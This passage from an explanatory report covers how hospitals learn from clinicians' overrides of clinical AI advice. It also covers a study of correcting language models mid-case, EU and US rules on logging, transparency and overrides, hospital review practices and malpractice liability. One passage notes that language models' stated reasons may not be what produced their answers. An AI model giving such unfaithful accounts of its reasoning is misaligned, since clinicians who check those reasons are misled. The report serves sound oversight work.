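Choosing other values for *β₀* and *β₁* doesn't always help. If the software rates the two groups at 0.4 and 0.9, the more capable clinicians count at most 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25 times as much as the others, and the correct advice is still outweighed. The remedy therefore depends on measuring capability well.

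Singh and colleagues propose weighting all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks. A reward model trained on overrides from those weeks would favour referral, because 35 of the 50 clinicians chose it. If the software then rated clinicians by how well that model predicted their choices, it would rate the 35 as more capable than the other 15. Weighting overrides by those ratings would reinforce the error the weights were meant to correct.

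The design includes two safeguards. The software starts with rough ratings of clinicians' capability based on credentials, experience and specialty. The developers also test the finished model on separate cases with known outcomes. If the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes, they start again with stronger assumptions about capability. This test needs careful causal analysis, because treatment alters outcomes and sicker patients get different treatment. Singh and colleagues say their method requires this analysis but do not develop it.

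### Shared bias, uncritical acceptance and missing advice

Even with perfect capability ratings, the system could learn a bad habit that experienced clinicians share, and giving those clinicians more weight would make it adopt the habit faster. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that one such habit could be treating minority patients differently without a clinical reason. Their framework has no fairness constraint, and they consider one necessary before large-scale use.

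Acceptances can mislead as well. One of the paper's imaginary clinicians accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so her acceptance is almost no evidence of whether the advice is right. Suppose 5 of the 15 clinicians who accepted the heart drug were like her, and the software correctly gave them the low weight. In the first row of the table, the votes for the drug would fall from 41.3 to 32.5, and referral would win. If the software failed to identify such clinicians, it would count their acceptances as support for whatever it recommended, including its mistakes. Identifying them requires outcome data, which a new system does not have.

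The hardest error to detect is the software's failure to give advice it used to give. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override referral advice, so the software shows it less often and fails to flag patients who need a specialist. When those patients deteriorate, nothing in the log connects their decline to the missing advice. The override rate also falls, which looks like an improvement.

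Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the system with clinical guidelines, tracking the recommendations it has stopped making, and occasionally reintroducing some of them. Showing these to the same clinicians might only produce the same overrides, so somebody would also have to check whether the recommendations were right. A hospital with fewer resources could weight clinicians' responses by their experience and watch whether the system's advice drifts towards simpler treatments.

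All of this is still a proposal. Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, a company deploying a system of this kind under contracts that tie payment to patients' outcomes. They argue that such contracts produce the best data for learning from overrides. They say validation is under way but report no results, so nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its capability ratings are accurate enough to protect correct advice.

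### Correcting a language model during a case

A clinician can also give feedback to a language model while it is still advising on the patient. Chen and colleagues tested whether such feedback makes the model's later advice safer. They replayed 300 cases in stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an AI system recommended tests and treatment using only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. Seven systems worked on the cases from a Chinese hospital and four on the rest.

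The team first looked at cases in which the system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, and counted how many had passed through a decision with potential for moderate or severe harm:

| Source | Cases | Average checkpoints | Passed through a potentially harmful decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cardiology department | 96 | 4.8 | 55.2% |
| American cardiology admissions | 96 | 5.8 | 76.2% |
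| Teaching cases from several specialties | 108 | 2.7 | 39.6% |

Final diagnostic accuracy was a poor guide to whether decisions made during a case were safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action, which an override log would not record.

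The percentages count cases with at least one potentially harmful decision, so they rise with the number of decisions per case. If each decision independently had a 20% chance of being potentially harmful, 59% of cases with four decisions would include at least one. This may partly explain why the American cases, which had the most checkpoints, looked worst. The 55.2% figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 43% to 67%. Because the audit did not include the patients' own doctors, it can't show whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

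Chen and colleagues then took 150 cases in which a system had made a first serious error and continued each in several ways. In one version, the system was told only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, it received a structured correction that described the problem, the right action and the reason.

| | Bare rejection | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
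| First error resolved at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and the new decision defensible | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated potentially unsafe element within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A clinician who only clicks "reject" gives a language model very little information. For every 100 errors, structured corrections fixed about 49 more than bare rejections did, but led to about 10 more cases with a new risk. That is a good trade-off if the risks are similar in severity, though someone still has to check what the system recommends next. The same correction in ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of errors, so the content of the correction mattered rather than its format.

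The corrections themselves seldom introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that some went out of date. In the sepsis example, "recent surgery explains the high lactate" might be right on Monday, but a system that kept applying it could dismiss a new infection on Wednesday. After structured corrections, 21% of the new problems were claims that the current evidence did not support, compared with 13% after bare rejections, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The corrections seem to have come from a language model, so the experiment does not show how well feedback from busy clinicians would work.

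### Physician calibration and replayed records

The language model used to score the systems' decisions labelled 50.0% of them potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the physicians' reference ratings. Chen and colleagues therefore used human ratings to correct the totals.

The researchers grouped the 1,289 replayed cases (counting each system's run through a case separately) by the language model's verdicts and drew a random sample of 300, with extra cases from the groups it had flagged. For each decision in the sample, they usually used the median of three human ratings. Each sampled case then represented the unread cases in its group. Suppose the language model flagged 500 of 1,000 cases, and physicians found harm in 50 of the 100 flagged cases they read and 2 of the 25 unflagged cases they read. Applying those rates to each group of 500 gives an estimate of 250 + 40 = 290 harmful cases,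 or 29%, instead of the language model's 50%.

Calibration corrects for the language model's strictness, but not for disagreement among physicians about what is harmful. When ten raters judged the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate had a kappa of only 0.16. A different panel might have produced a figure well above or below 55.2%.

The cases were also recordings of past care. If a system recommended a scan that the real doctors never ordered, no result appeared at the next checkpoint. If it withheld a drug that they gave, the patient still improved. Chen and colleagues therefore rated foreseeable harm rather than observing actual harm. The American sample also left out patients who died or went to intensive care, for whom a wrong decision could have mattered most. To find out whether corrections protect patients, researchers would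 have to follow cases in which the system's advice could change treatment.

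## What the law requires

A hospital can learn from clinicians' overrides only if its software records them, and the law requires such records only in some cases. The European Union's AI Act will require developers to build logging into most AI that advises on diagnosis or treatment. The United States has no equivalent rule for all decision support, but federally certified software must be able to export clinicians' responses to some kinds of alerts. Both the EU and the United States also have rules on what clinicians must be able to understand about the advice and on their freedom to reject it.

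### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines through two lists. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the regulation on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that one of these laws covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so a sepsis model like COMPOSER would normally be high-risk.

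Annex III lists uses of AI, such as hiring and border control. Its few medical entries cover the triage of emergency patients, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance.

A simple rule-based alert probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Veterans Affairs alert that counts abnormal findings would be an example.

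In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Systems listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, and products under Annex I, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Emergency triage software that is also a medical device falls under both annexes, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Software already on sale before its date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital could therefore use an older sepsis model for years without the logging that the Act requires of a new one.

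Most of these duties may end up not applying to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the device regulations to another part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission would instead add these requirements through later rules under device law. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so August 2028 is still the date to plan for.

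Article 25 may also apply to hospitals that retrain a purchased model on their own overrides. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the developer. Changes that the original developer planned and the outside body assessed before sale do not count as substantial.

### Keeping a log in Europe

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its everyday operation. The Act does not specify which fields a sepsis model's log must contain. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who verified the result.

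The developer therefore has to work out what the three purposes require. A log of scores, model versions and error messages would clearly serve them. It is arguable whether the log must also contain the nurse's response. A developer can hardly monitor how an alert performs in practice without knowing whether anybody followed it, but Article 12 does not mention acceptance or override. Technical standards may eventually settle this. Until then, a hospital that wants the log to include the response, the display time and the stated reason should ask for them in its contract.

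Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the hospital to each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The articles do not require a shared identifier, so both could comply and still be unable to match their logs.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for clinical purposes. If a patient dies of sepsis in January and the family asks in September why nobody acted on an alert, a hospital that deletes its logs after six months would have the chart but no record of what the software displayed. The hospital could be in breach, because a period suited to the system's purpose may well be longer than six months, but the Act does not specify how much longer. The developer must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the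 market, so a general description of the model can still exist after every record of what it did for a particular patient has been deleted.

### Exporting overrides in the United States

American hospitals face a narrower but more specific rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but National Law Review explains that hospitals and clinicians need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians had certified software, according to survey figures in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

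ONC (2024) rewrote the certification rules for decision support in a regulation known as HTI-1. As set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must be able to export feedback data in a format that a computer can process, with at least these fields:

- the intervention
- the action taken
- any feedback the user gave
- the user
- the date
- the location.

The minimum fields are enough to calculate how often each department overrides an alert, but not to judge whether the overrides were right, because they don't identify the patient whose chart a reviewer would need to check. They also omit the version of the alert, the values that triggered it and the time in seconds, so a reviewer couldn't work out how long a nurse had the alert on the screen. Two hospitals could also export different "action taken" categories for the same response, because ONC's *DSI Benefits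 for Clinicians* (2024) says clinicians can work out a suitable range of actions with their developer.

The rule applies to the software's capabilities and does not require a hospital to collect, read or keep feedback.

The biggest limitation of the feedback requirement is that it has never been compulsory for predictive interventions. ONC's *Decision support interventions* describes these as using models that "derive relationships from training data", unlike evidence-based interventions, such as a warning built on a published guideline. In April 2023, when the rule was still a proposal, ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) described feedback as a way to improve the quality of all interventions. For the final rule, however, ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the feedback function only for evidence-based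 interventions.

Certified American software must export responses to a rule-based sepsis alert, whose logic anybody can check by hand, but not responses to a neural network that predicts the same illness. The European AI Act does nearly the opposite, since its logging duty would cover the neural network and probably not the rule-based alert. ONC does not assess individual models, so developers decide for themselves which of their products are predictive.

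ONC's latest revision of the rules, HTI-5, keeps the feedback requirement for evidence-based interventions and changes only its paragraph number, according to National Law Review. HTI-5 was published on 28 October 2026 and is effective from 28 December.

ONC also kept its privacy and security criteria, which it had proposed to remove. These require certified software to record who viewed or changed a patient's data and when. The resulting log can show that a nurse opened the chart at 14:41, which helps in checking other records, but it was not designed to capture what a model recommended or how the nurse responded.

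### Informing the clinician

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. The instructions must also describe how to collect and interpret the logs.

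Nearly all of this documents the model in general. The instructions must describe any technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output, but only "where applicable". A developer might argue that clear instructions and well-tested scores meet the requirement without a list of top reasons for each patient, and the wording does not rule that out. If a developer does add such a list, no provision specifically requires testing whether it is faithful to the model. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate, but does not mention its explanations.

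In the United States, HTI-1 required more documentation than explanation. Certified software had to support "source attributes", a standard set of facts about each intervention. For a predictive model, these included its intended use, its training data, its test performance and who maintained it. People often compared the set to a model card. Developers also had to analyse and manage the risks of the predictive models they supplied and review the information every year.

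HTI-5 removes all of these requirements. According to Legal 500, it drops the source attribute requirements for both kinds of intervention and the risk-management duties for predictive ones. ONC does not require developers to take anything out, so software that held this information in December can still hold it in January. But a hospital that wants it from a new vendor will have to negotiate for it.

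### ONC's reasons and the hospitals' objections

ONC's case rests partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the material, according to National Law Review. When it proposed the rule, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, Reed Smith reported. The rule as a whole is meant to free developers' time for other work. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that reducing burden and increasing competition will give healthcare providers more choice, and the health department expects savings of more than $1.5 billion.

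The finding about use is plausible, but it is weak evidence of whether the information was worth having. Few nurses would open a description of the training data while a patient with suspected sepsis waits. The hospital committee that decides whether to buy the model needs that description once, and a count of clicks by bedside staff would barely reflect that use. A fairer test would have been whether hospitals with access to source attributes rejected unsuitable models more often or caught problems sooner.

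Hospitals objected to the proposal over cost and responsibility. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion unchanged (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*). Hospital and clinician groups argued that without standard disclosures, they would have to take on the work of vetting AI (Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026)). Other commenters feared that developers would sell the removed features back as optional extras.

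In response to the last point, ONC said that customers probably pay for these features already and that separate charges would at least make the price visible. In its own economic analysis, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than lower their prices. That leaves the hospitals' main objection largely unanswered. If 200 hospitals buy the same sepsis model and each has to obtain and check the test results itself, they repeat the same work 200 times. A large academic centre can demand the information in its contract, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer people who can interpret it.

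ONC has said it may address AI oversight again in a later rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that rule would include new transparency requirements. In the meantime, developers may still have to disclose information under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law or medical device rules.

### Independent review as a condition for avoiding device regulation

American device law gives developers a strong reason to explain their software's advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

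1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

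Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it can count as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then require evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, as it did with the Johns Hopkins sepsis system. A good enough explanation can therefore help keep software from being regulated as a device.

The first condition limits this effect, because a network that reads chest X-rays is outside the exemption no matter how clear its heat maps are. For models that use ordinary record data, whether the exemption applies may depend entirely on the fourth condition and on what counts as the "basis" of a recommendation.

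In guidance it revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe, in plain language, the intended patients, the inputs, the algorithm's general logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. The software should also point out relevant facts about the individual case, such as missing or unusual values. Developers can describe machine learning in these terms, so an opaque model is not automatically a device. The FDA does not expect clinicians to retrace a neural network's calculations. The guidance is not binding, and a court could read the statute differently.

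This approach relies on documentation more than on explanations of single outputs, much as Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on validation. But to judge the advice for one patient independently, clinicians still have to assess the patient themselves. The software helps mainly by showing them the relevant findings.

Language models make the condition harder to apply because, as the hint experiments showed, their stated reasons may not be what produced their answers. The statute doesn't specify whether the "basis" for a recommendation is the reasons that support it or those that produced it. A model might recommend an antibiotic, give three medical reasons and cite a guideline. The clinician can check the reasons against the chart and read the guideline, which looks like independent review but may not reveal what produced the recommendation. For the patient's safety, the supporting reasons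 probably matter more, provided that the clinician has time to check them.

Many alerts fail because clinicians have too little time to review them. The FDA considers a clinician who must act urgently unlikely to be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and it treats software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis or stroke, as a device. A longer explanation would not solve this problem, because the clinician would have more to read in the same few seconds.

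In its 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its earlier position that software should offer a choice of options to qualify. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. A clinician who sees one option has less prompting to think of alternatives, so the quality of the supporting information matters more.

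### Explaining a decision to the patient

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person has a right to an explanation from an organisation that made a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The right applies if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

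The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. These include emergency triage software, so a patient whom it ranked as low priority could use the right. Sepsis scores, cancer-detection programs and dosing recommendations are generally not covered, because they are high-risk as medical devices under Annex I. Article 86 therefore does not cover most of the clinical AI that the Act regulates. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but mainly where no human made the decision, and a clinician normally does.

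Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital does not have to explain the model's calculations. For the triage patient, it might be enough to say that the software proposed the third of five priority levels because of the recorded pulse and temperature, and that a nurse reviewed the proposal and agreed. A good audit log lets the hospital give that answer without having to reconstruct the software's role from memory.

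An override could complicate the patient's right to an explanation under Article 86. If the software proposed urgent care and the nurse chose to let the patient wait, the hospital might argue that the decision was not based on the software's output. If that argument succeeded, the patient would have no claim under Article 86, although they would probably most want to see the record of the rejected advice.

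### Freedom to override

The AI Act's most explicit rules on overrides are in Article 14. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These people must also be able to interpret the output, interrupt the system and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

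The word "authority" matters in a hospital because a nurse who can dismiss an alert but has to answer to a manager for every dismissal is not very free to do so. But the Act does not require clinicians to record an override or the reason for it, beyond whatever Article 12 implies. It also doesn't require that rejecting advice take no more clicks than accepting it.

The ability to override is a modest protection, since physicians in the simulated intensive care unit still let some unsafe doses through. Awareness of automation bias is even harder to demonstrate, because a developer can add a warning to the instructions without changing what anyone does. To get evidence that oversight works, a regulator would have to ask for tests with deliberately wrong advice, which Article 14 does not require.

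US federal law has no comparable general rule requiring decision support to allow an override. The Cures Act comes closest, because it exempts such software from device regulation only if the developer does not intend clinicians to rely primarily on it.

Two states have added their own duties. Texas practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment must tell patients that they use it and must review the records it creates according to the state medical board's standard. The law doesn't specify how to document the review. California's rule applies to insurers, not to bedside advice. A health plan may use AI to assess treatment requests, but only a licensed professional can refuse one as medically unnecessary, and the plan must make the tool available for inspection.

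### Who must keep or show what

| Who | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of AI that is a high-risk medical device in the EU | Build in logging, user information and a way to override; keep logs under its control for at least six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospital using such a device in the EU | Keep logs under its control for at least six months; assign competent people with authority to oversee it | 2 August 2028 |
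| Developers and hospitals, for emergency triage AI in the EU | The same duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Hospital using emergency triage AI in the EU | Explain the AI's role to a patient who qualifies under Article 86 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Developer of certified record software in the US | Let users give feedback on evidence-based alerts and make it exportable | 2025, and still required under HTI-5 |
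| The same developer | Support source attributes, and manage the risks of predictive models it supplies | 2025, but not required from 28 December 2026 |
| US developer that wants to avoid device regulation | Enable clinicians to review the basis of each recommendation, and meet the other conditions | In force since 2016; FDA guidance revised January 2026 |
| Practitioner in Texas | Review records created with AI and tell patients about its use | 1 September 2025 |
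| Health plan in California | Leave refusals on medical grounds to a licensed professional; allow inspection of the tool | 1 January 2025 |

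## Who reviews the records, and who answers for them

European and American law can require a hospital or its suppliers to keep a log, but neither specifies who should review the overrides in it or how often, so hospitals have to decide that themselves. They also have to decide who can see which clinician rejected which advice, because an entry that helps fix a sepsis model can also be used in a lawsuit against a nurse.

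### Incident reports at Duke and MedStar

Duke Health, in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms through a central programme. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), the programme's director, Nicoleta Economou, described how it handles problems. Duke is adding a flag to its existing patient-safety reporting system so that staff can indicate when an algorithm was involved in an incident. Other complaints go to an inbox that the AI governance team reads. Clinicians who understand AI help to review some of these reports. They look for the root cause together with the people accountable for the tool, but reach their own conclusion, because people who run a model have a motive to blame something else.

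The flag works only if staff realise that an algorithm played a part. MedStar Health in Maryland has a similar mechanism, and Raj Ratwani, who directs its human-factors research, calls it "a weak solution" for this reason. A nurse who reports that a patient got antibiotics too late may not know that a model had scored the patient as low-risk. A hospital with a complete log could avoid the problem by checking what its models had produced for every patient in an incident report.

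MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools repeatedly. Ratwani compares the plan to the Leapfrog evaluation, in which hospitals enter orders for invented patients to see whether their software catches the dangerous orders. Such tests can find faults before anyone reports them.

### Sampling, escalation and the off switch

Duke's process, as Economou describes it, begins when somebody notices a problem. Reviewing overrides also requires someone to read entries that nobody has complained about. The article gives no sampling schedule and doesn't identify who may switch a model off.

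Published proposals fill some of these gaps. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool and an oversight group with clinical, technical, safety and legal expertise. Before launch, the group would approve what the hospital will measure, how often it will review the results and where staff should report incidents. The hospital would also keep its own record of the version in use instead of relying on the vendor's. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds a rollback plan, to be written before launch.

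A hospital could combine these pieces as follows for an alert that fires about 235 times a month, as San Diego's did. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Check alert counts, override rates and unanswered alerts | Analyst | Weekly |
| Read the charts for 15 overridden alerts, 15 accepted ones and 10 patients who scored just below the threshold | Two clinicians from another department | Monthly |
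| Look up the model's output for every reported sepsis incident | Patient-safety team | Within two working days |
| Suspend the alert | Clinical owner or on-call deputy | At once, if a dangerous fault could recur |
| Choose between repair, restricted use and withdrawal | Oversight group | Within a week of a suspension |
| Send the vendor the inputs, scores, version and findings, without staff names | Clinical owner | After each confirmed fault |

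At ten minutes a chart, the monthly reading would take the two clinicians about 13 hours in total. They would find common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If 2% of overrides were dangerous, a sample of 15 would include at least one only 26% of the time, although a year's samples would almost certainly include one. The hospital therefore also needs the incident reports.

A jump in overrides is a reason to read more charts, but a dose that is ten times too high because the software confused two units is a reason to suspend the advice that day, even if it has happened only once. Al-Horani and Tadesse would also require a check after six months even if no measure had changed, and they end every review by documenting the decision. Without that record, the next reviewer can't tell whether the group examined a problem and accepted it or never saw it.

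One person should be able to suspend a model, because a committee may take days to meet. But if a sepsis alert prevents deaths, patients lose that protection while it is off, so the rollback plan should specify what takes its place, such as the previous version or a rule-based alert. Returning the model to service is less urgent and can wait for the committee.

Hospitals also have to share their findings externally. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends escalating serious incidents to manufacturers and to the authorities where the rules require it. A vendor that learns of a units error at one hospital can check whether its other customers have the same fault, which no hospital could do alone.

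### How common review is after launch

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, published in November, Yesil (2026) concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The paper reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, though nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

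The finding does not support that conclusion. Yesil does not name the review, so it is hard to check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as formal. A paper may describe how a team built and launched a model without mentioning a committee that has met every month since. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployment studies, they could plausibly include none that describe formal oversight when up to about a quarter of all such studies do. Programmes such as Duke's, and the Vanderbilt clinicians who reviewed 84 alerts, show that some hospitals do review their software after launch. The finding does suggest that researchers seldom consider oversight important enough to report, which leaves other hospitals with few examples to copy.

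TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had bought AI tools from outside, 92% had evaluated them, but the leaders disagreed about what validation meant. Some meant checking that the workflow functioned, while others included monitoring accuracy and safety over time. The 92% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many organisations monitor their tools after launch.

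Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026) gives much bleaker figures. In its survey, 84% of respondents said their organisations did not capture overrides consistently, and 75% reported no routine monitoring of performance after launch. These figures are weak evidence of how common the problems are, because they come from a press release in which a market-research firm and an AI consultancy promote a 90-day remedy for the same problems.

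Hospitals that want to monitor clinical AI better have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline, with limited advice on measures and statistics.

### A log entry in a malpractice case

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that this caused the harm. Either side can use a log entry as evidence on both points.

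Suppose the patient in the invented log entry had sepsis and died. The family's lawyer could use the log to show that the nurse had a correct warning on the screen and dismissed it after six seconds. The nurse's lawyer could point to the stated reason, recent surgery, and to hospital figures showing that four in five such alerts were false. The physician ordered antibiotics 39 minutes after the dismissal, so the lawyers would also argue over whether the delay mattered. If the software had stored only the click, the nurse would have to defend the decision from memory, perhaps years later.

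If a doctor instead accepts wrong advice, such as a dose ten times too high, the log can prove that the software recommended it. That may bring the vendor and the hospital into the case, but it is a poor excuse for a doctor who should have recognised the overdose. The log helps the doctor more when nobody at the bedside could have seen the error, for example because the software had used another patient's kidney test. It could also show that 40 colleagues had already overridden the same faulty advice, in which case the hospital would have to explain why nobody had read their overrides.

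*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the clinician's interpretation only when the output materially affects care, and departures from the advice only when they matter for safety. The aim is to record enough to reconstruct the decision without asking doctors to write a legal defence for every alert.

Jurors may be more likely to blame a clinician who rejected an AI warning. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient if they also learnt how often the AI's flags were wrong. The participants only read a short vignette,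 whereas jurors in a trial hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. But the result gives hospitals another reason to measure how many of their alerts are correct, since a clinician may need that number in court.

Overriding an AI tool also carries more legal risk than accepting its advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and risk a claim for delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Suppose specialists override 90 such flags and 2 of the patients turn out to have cancer. Those 2 can show a lawyer a time-stamped warning, while the other 88 may never know that they avoided a biopsy. A specialist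 who thinks mainly about liability will order too many biopsies, and the log will record these decisions as accepted flags.

### Whether clinician review protects patients

Regulators nevertheless rely on clinicians to catch errors. Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. This makes sense because a clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and notice facts that the software never received. A named person who must answer for a decision also has a reason to check it, and the patient has somebody to ask for an explanation. Review also helped in the simulated intensive care unit, where physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses.

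Critics reply that the other 17% would have reached patients, and that most errors are harder to spot than an extreme dose. Ratwani cites simulations in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and 75% missed an error in the draft. He does not blame the physicians, because people are generally poor at watching for occasional mistakes. Time for review is also short. In Black Book Research's survey, 59% of frequent users of AI reported spending at least half an hour a day supervising or correcting its output, and 82% said their employers did not count this time.

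In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for earlier choices made by developers and managers. Their white paper reports on Shared CAIRE, a British project that studied how decision support affects the clinicians who use it.

The project built mock tools for six kinds of decision support, ranging from tools that only displayed information to tools that dealt with the patient directly and left the clinician to approve or veto the result. Experienced NHS clinicians held simulated consultations with actors about whether to start insulin for diabetes or advise a caesarean section. Each clinician worked through three scenarios with three of the six tools, assigned at random. The team interviewed the clinicians, surveyed the actors, and asked other clinicians to read the transcripts and judge whether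 the decisions were appropriate. This review resembles the test British courts use, which depends largely on whether a responsible body of fellow professionals would support what the clinician did.

Clinicians and actors both worried about disagreements between the tool and the clinician, and they all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Their expectation doesn't show how a court would rule, but a doctor who expects to be blamed may practise defensively or stop using the tool. The clinicians' fears are real, though the funder, the MPS Foundation, is linked to an organisation that defends doctors against claims.

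Lawton and colleagues argue that software need not give recommendations by default. A tool could instead point out that a patient's kidney function is falling and leave the conclusion to the doctor, who would then avoid openly disagreeing with a machine. Reviewers would also have no acceptances or overrides to count, so they would have to judge the tool by whether doctors noticed what it showed them.

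### Dividing responsibility

In its framework of 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, addresses who should pay when clinical AI causes harm. The AMA presents the framework as a call for clear accountability. Under the framework, as summarised by Balonis (2026) in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, physicians answer for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise, and healthcare organisations answer for how they select, implement, govern and monitor AI. The AMA also holds that physician oversight cannot replace adequate evidence and sound design. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control.

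*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets contract clauses that protect vendors. Ratwani says contracts for electronic health records typically held the vendor harmless and left the liability with the healthcare provider. A vendor that isn't liable for its errors has less reason to ask for a hospital's override data.

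On 9 November the association's House of Delegates went further and voted to seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, as NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports. Under the same policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable if a defective product harmed a patient.

Such a law would make it easier for the thyroid specialist to override a false flag. It could also protect a doctor who ignores a correct warning about a dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the kind of alert that outpatient prescribers were usually wrong to override. A narrower rule might work better. Under it, rejecting the software's advice would not in itself be negligence, but the doctor would still have to meet the ordinary standard of care. None of these positions is law, and an association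 of physicians has an interest in moving liability away from its members.

A separate AMA framework, on AI agents that perform clinical functions, offers a more useful test. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A nurse who dismisses an alert without looking at an obviously ill patient has the knowledge and the control. But more of the responsibility belongs to the hospital if it set the threshold so low that nine alerts in ten were false, and its own log showed this for a year. Naming a responsible person can protect patients only if that person is able to change what went wrong.

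### When staff fear the log

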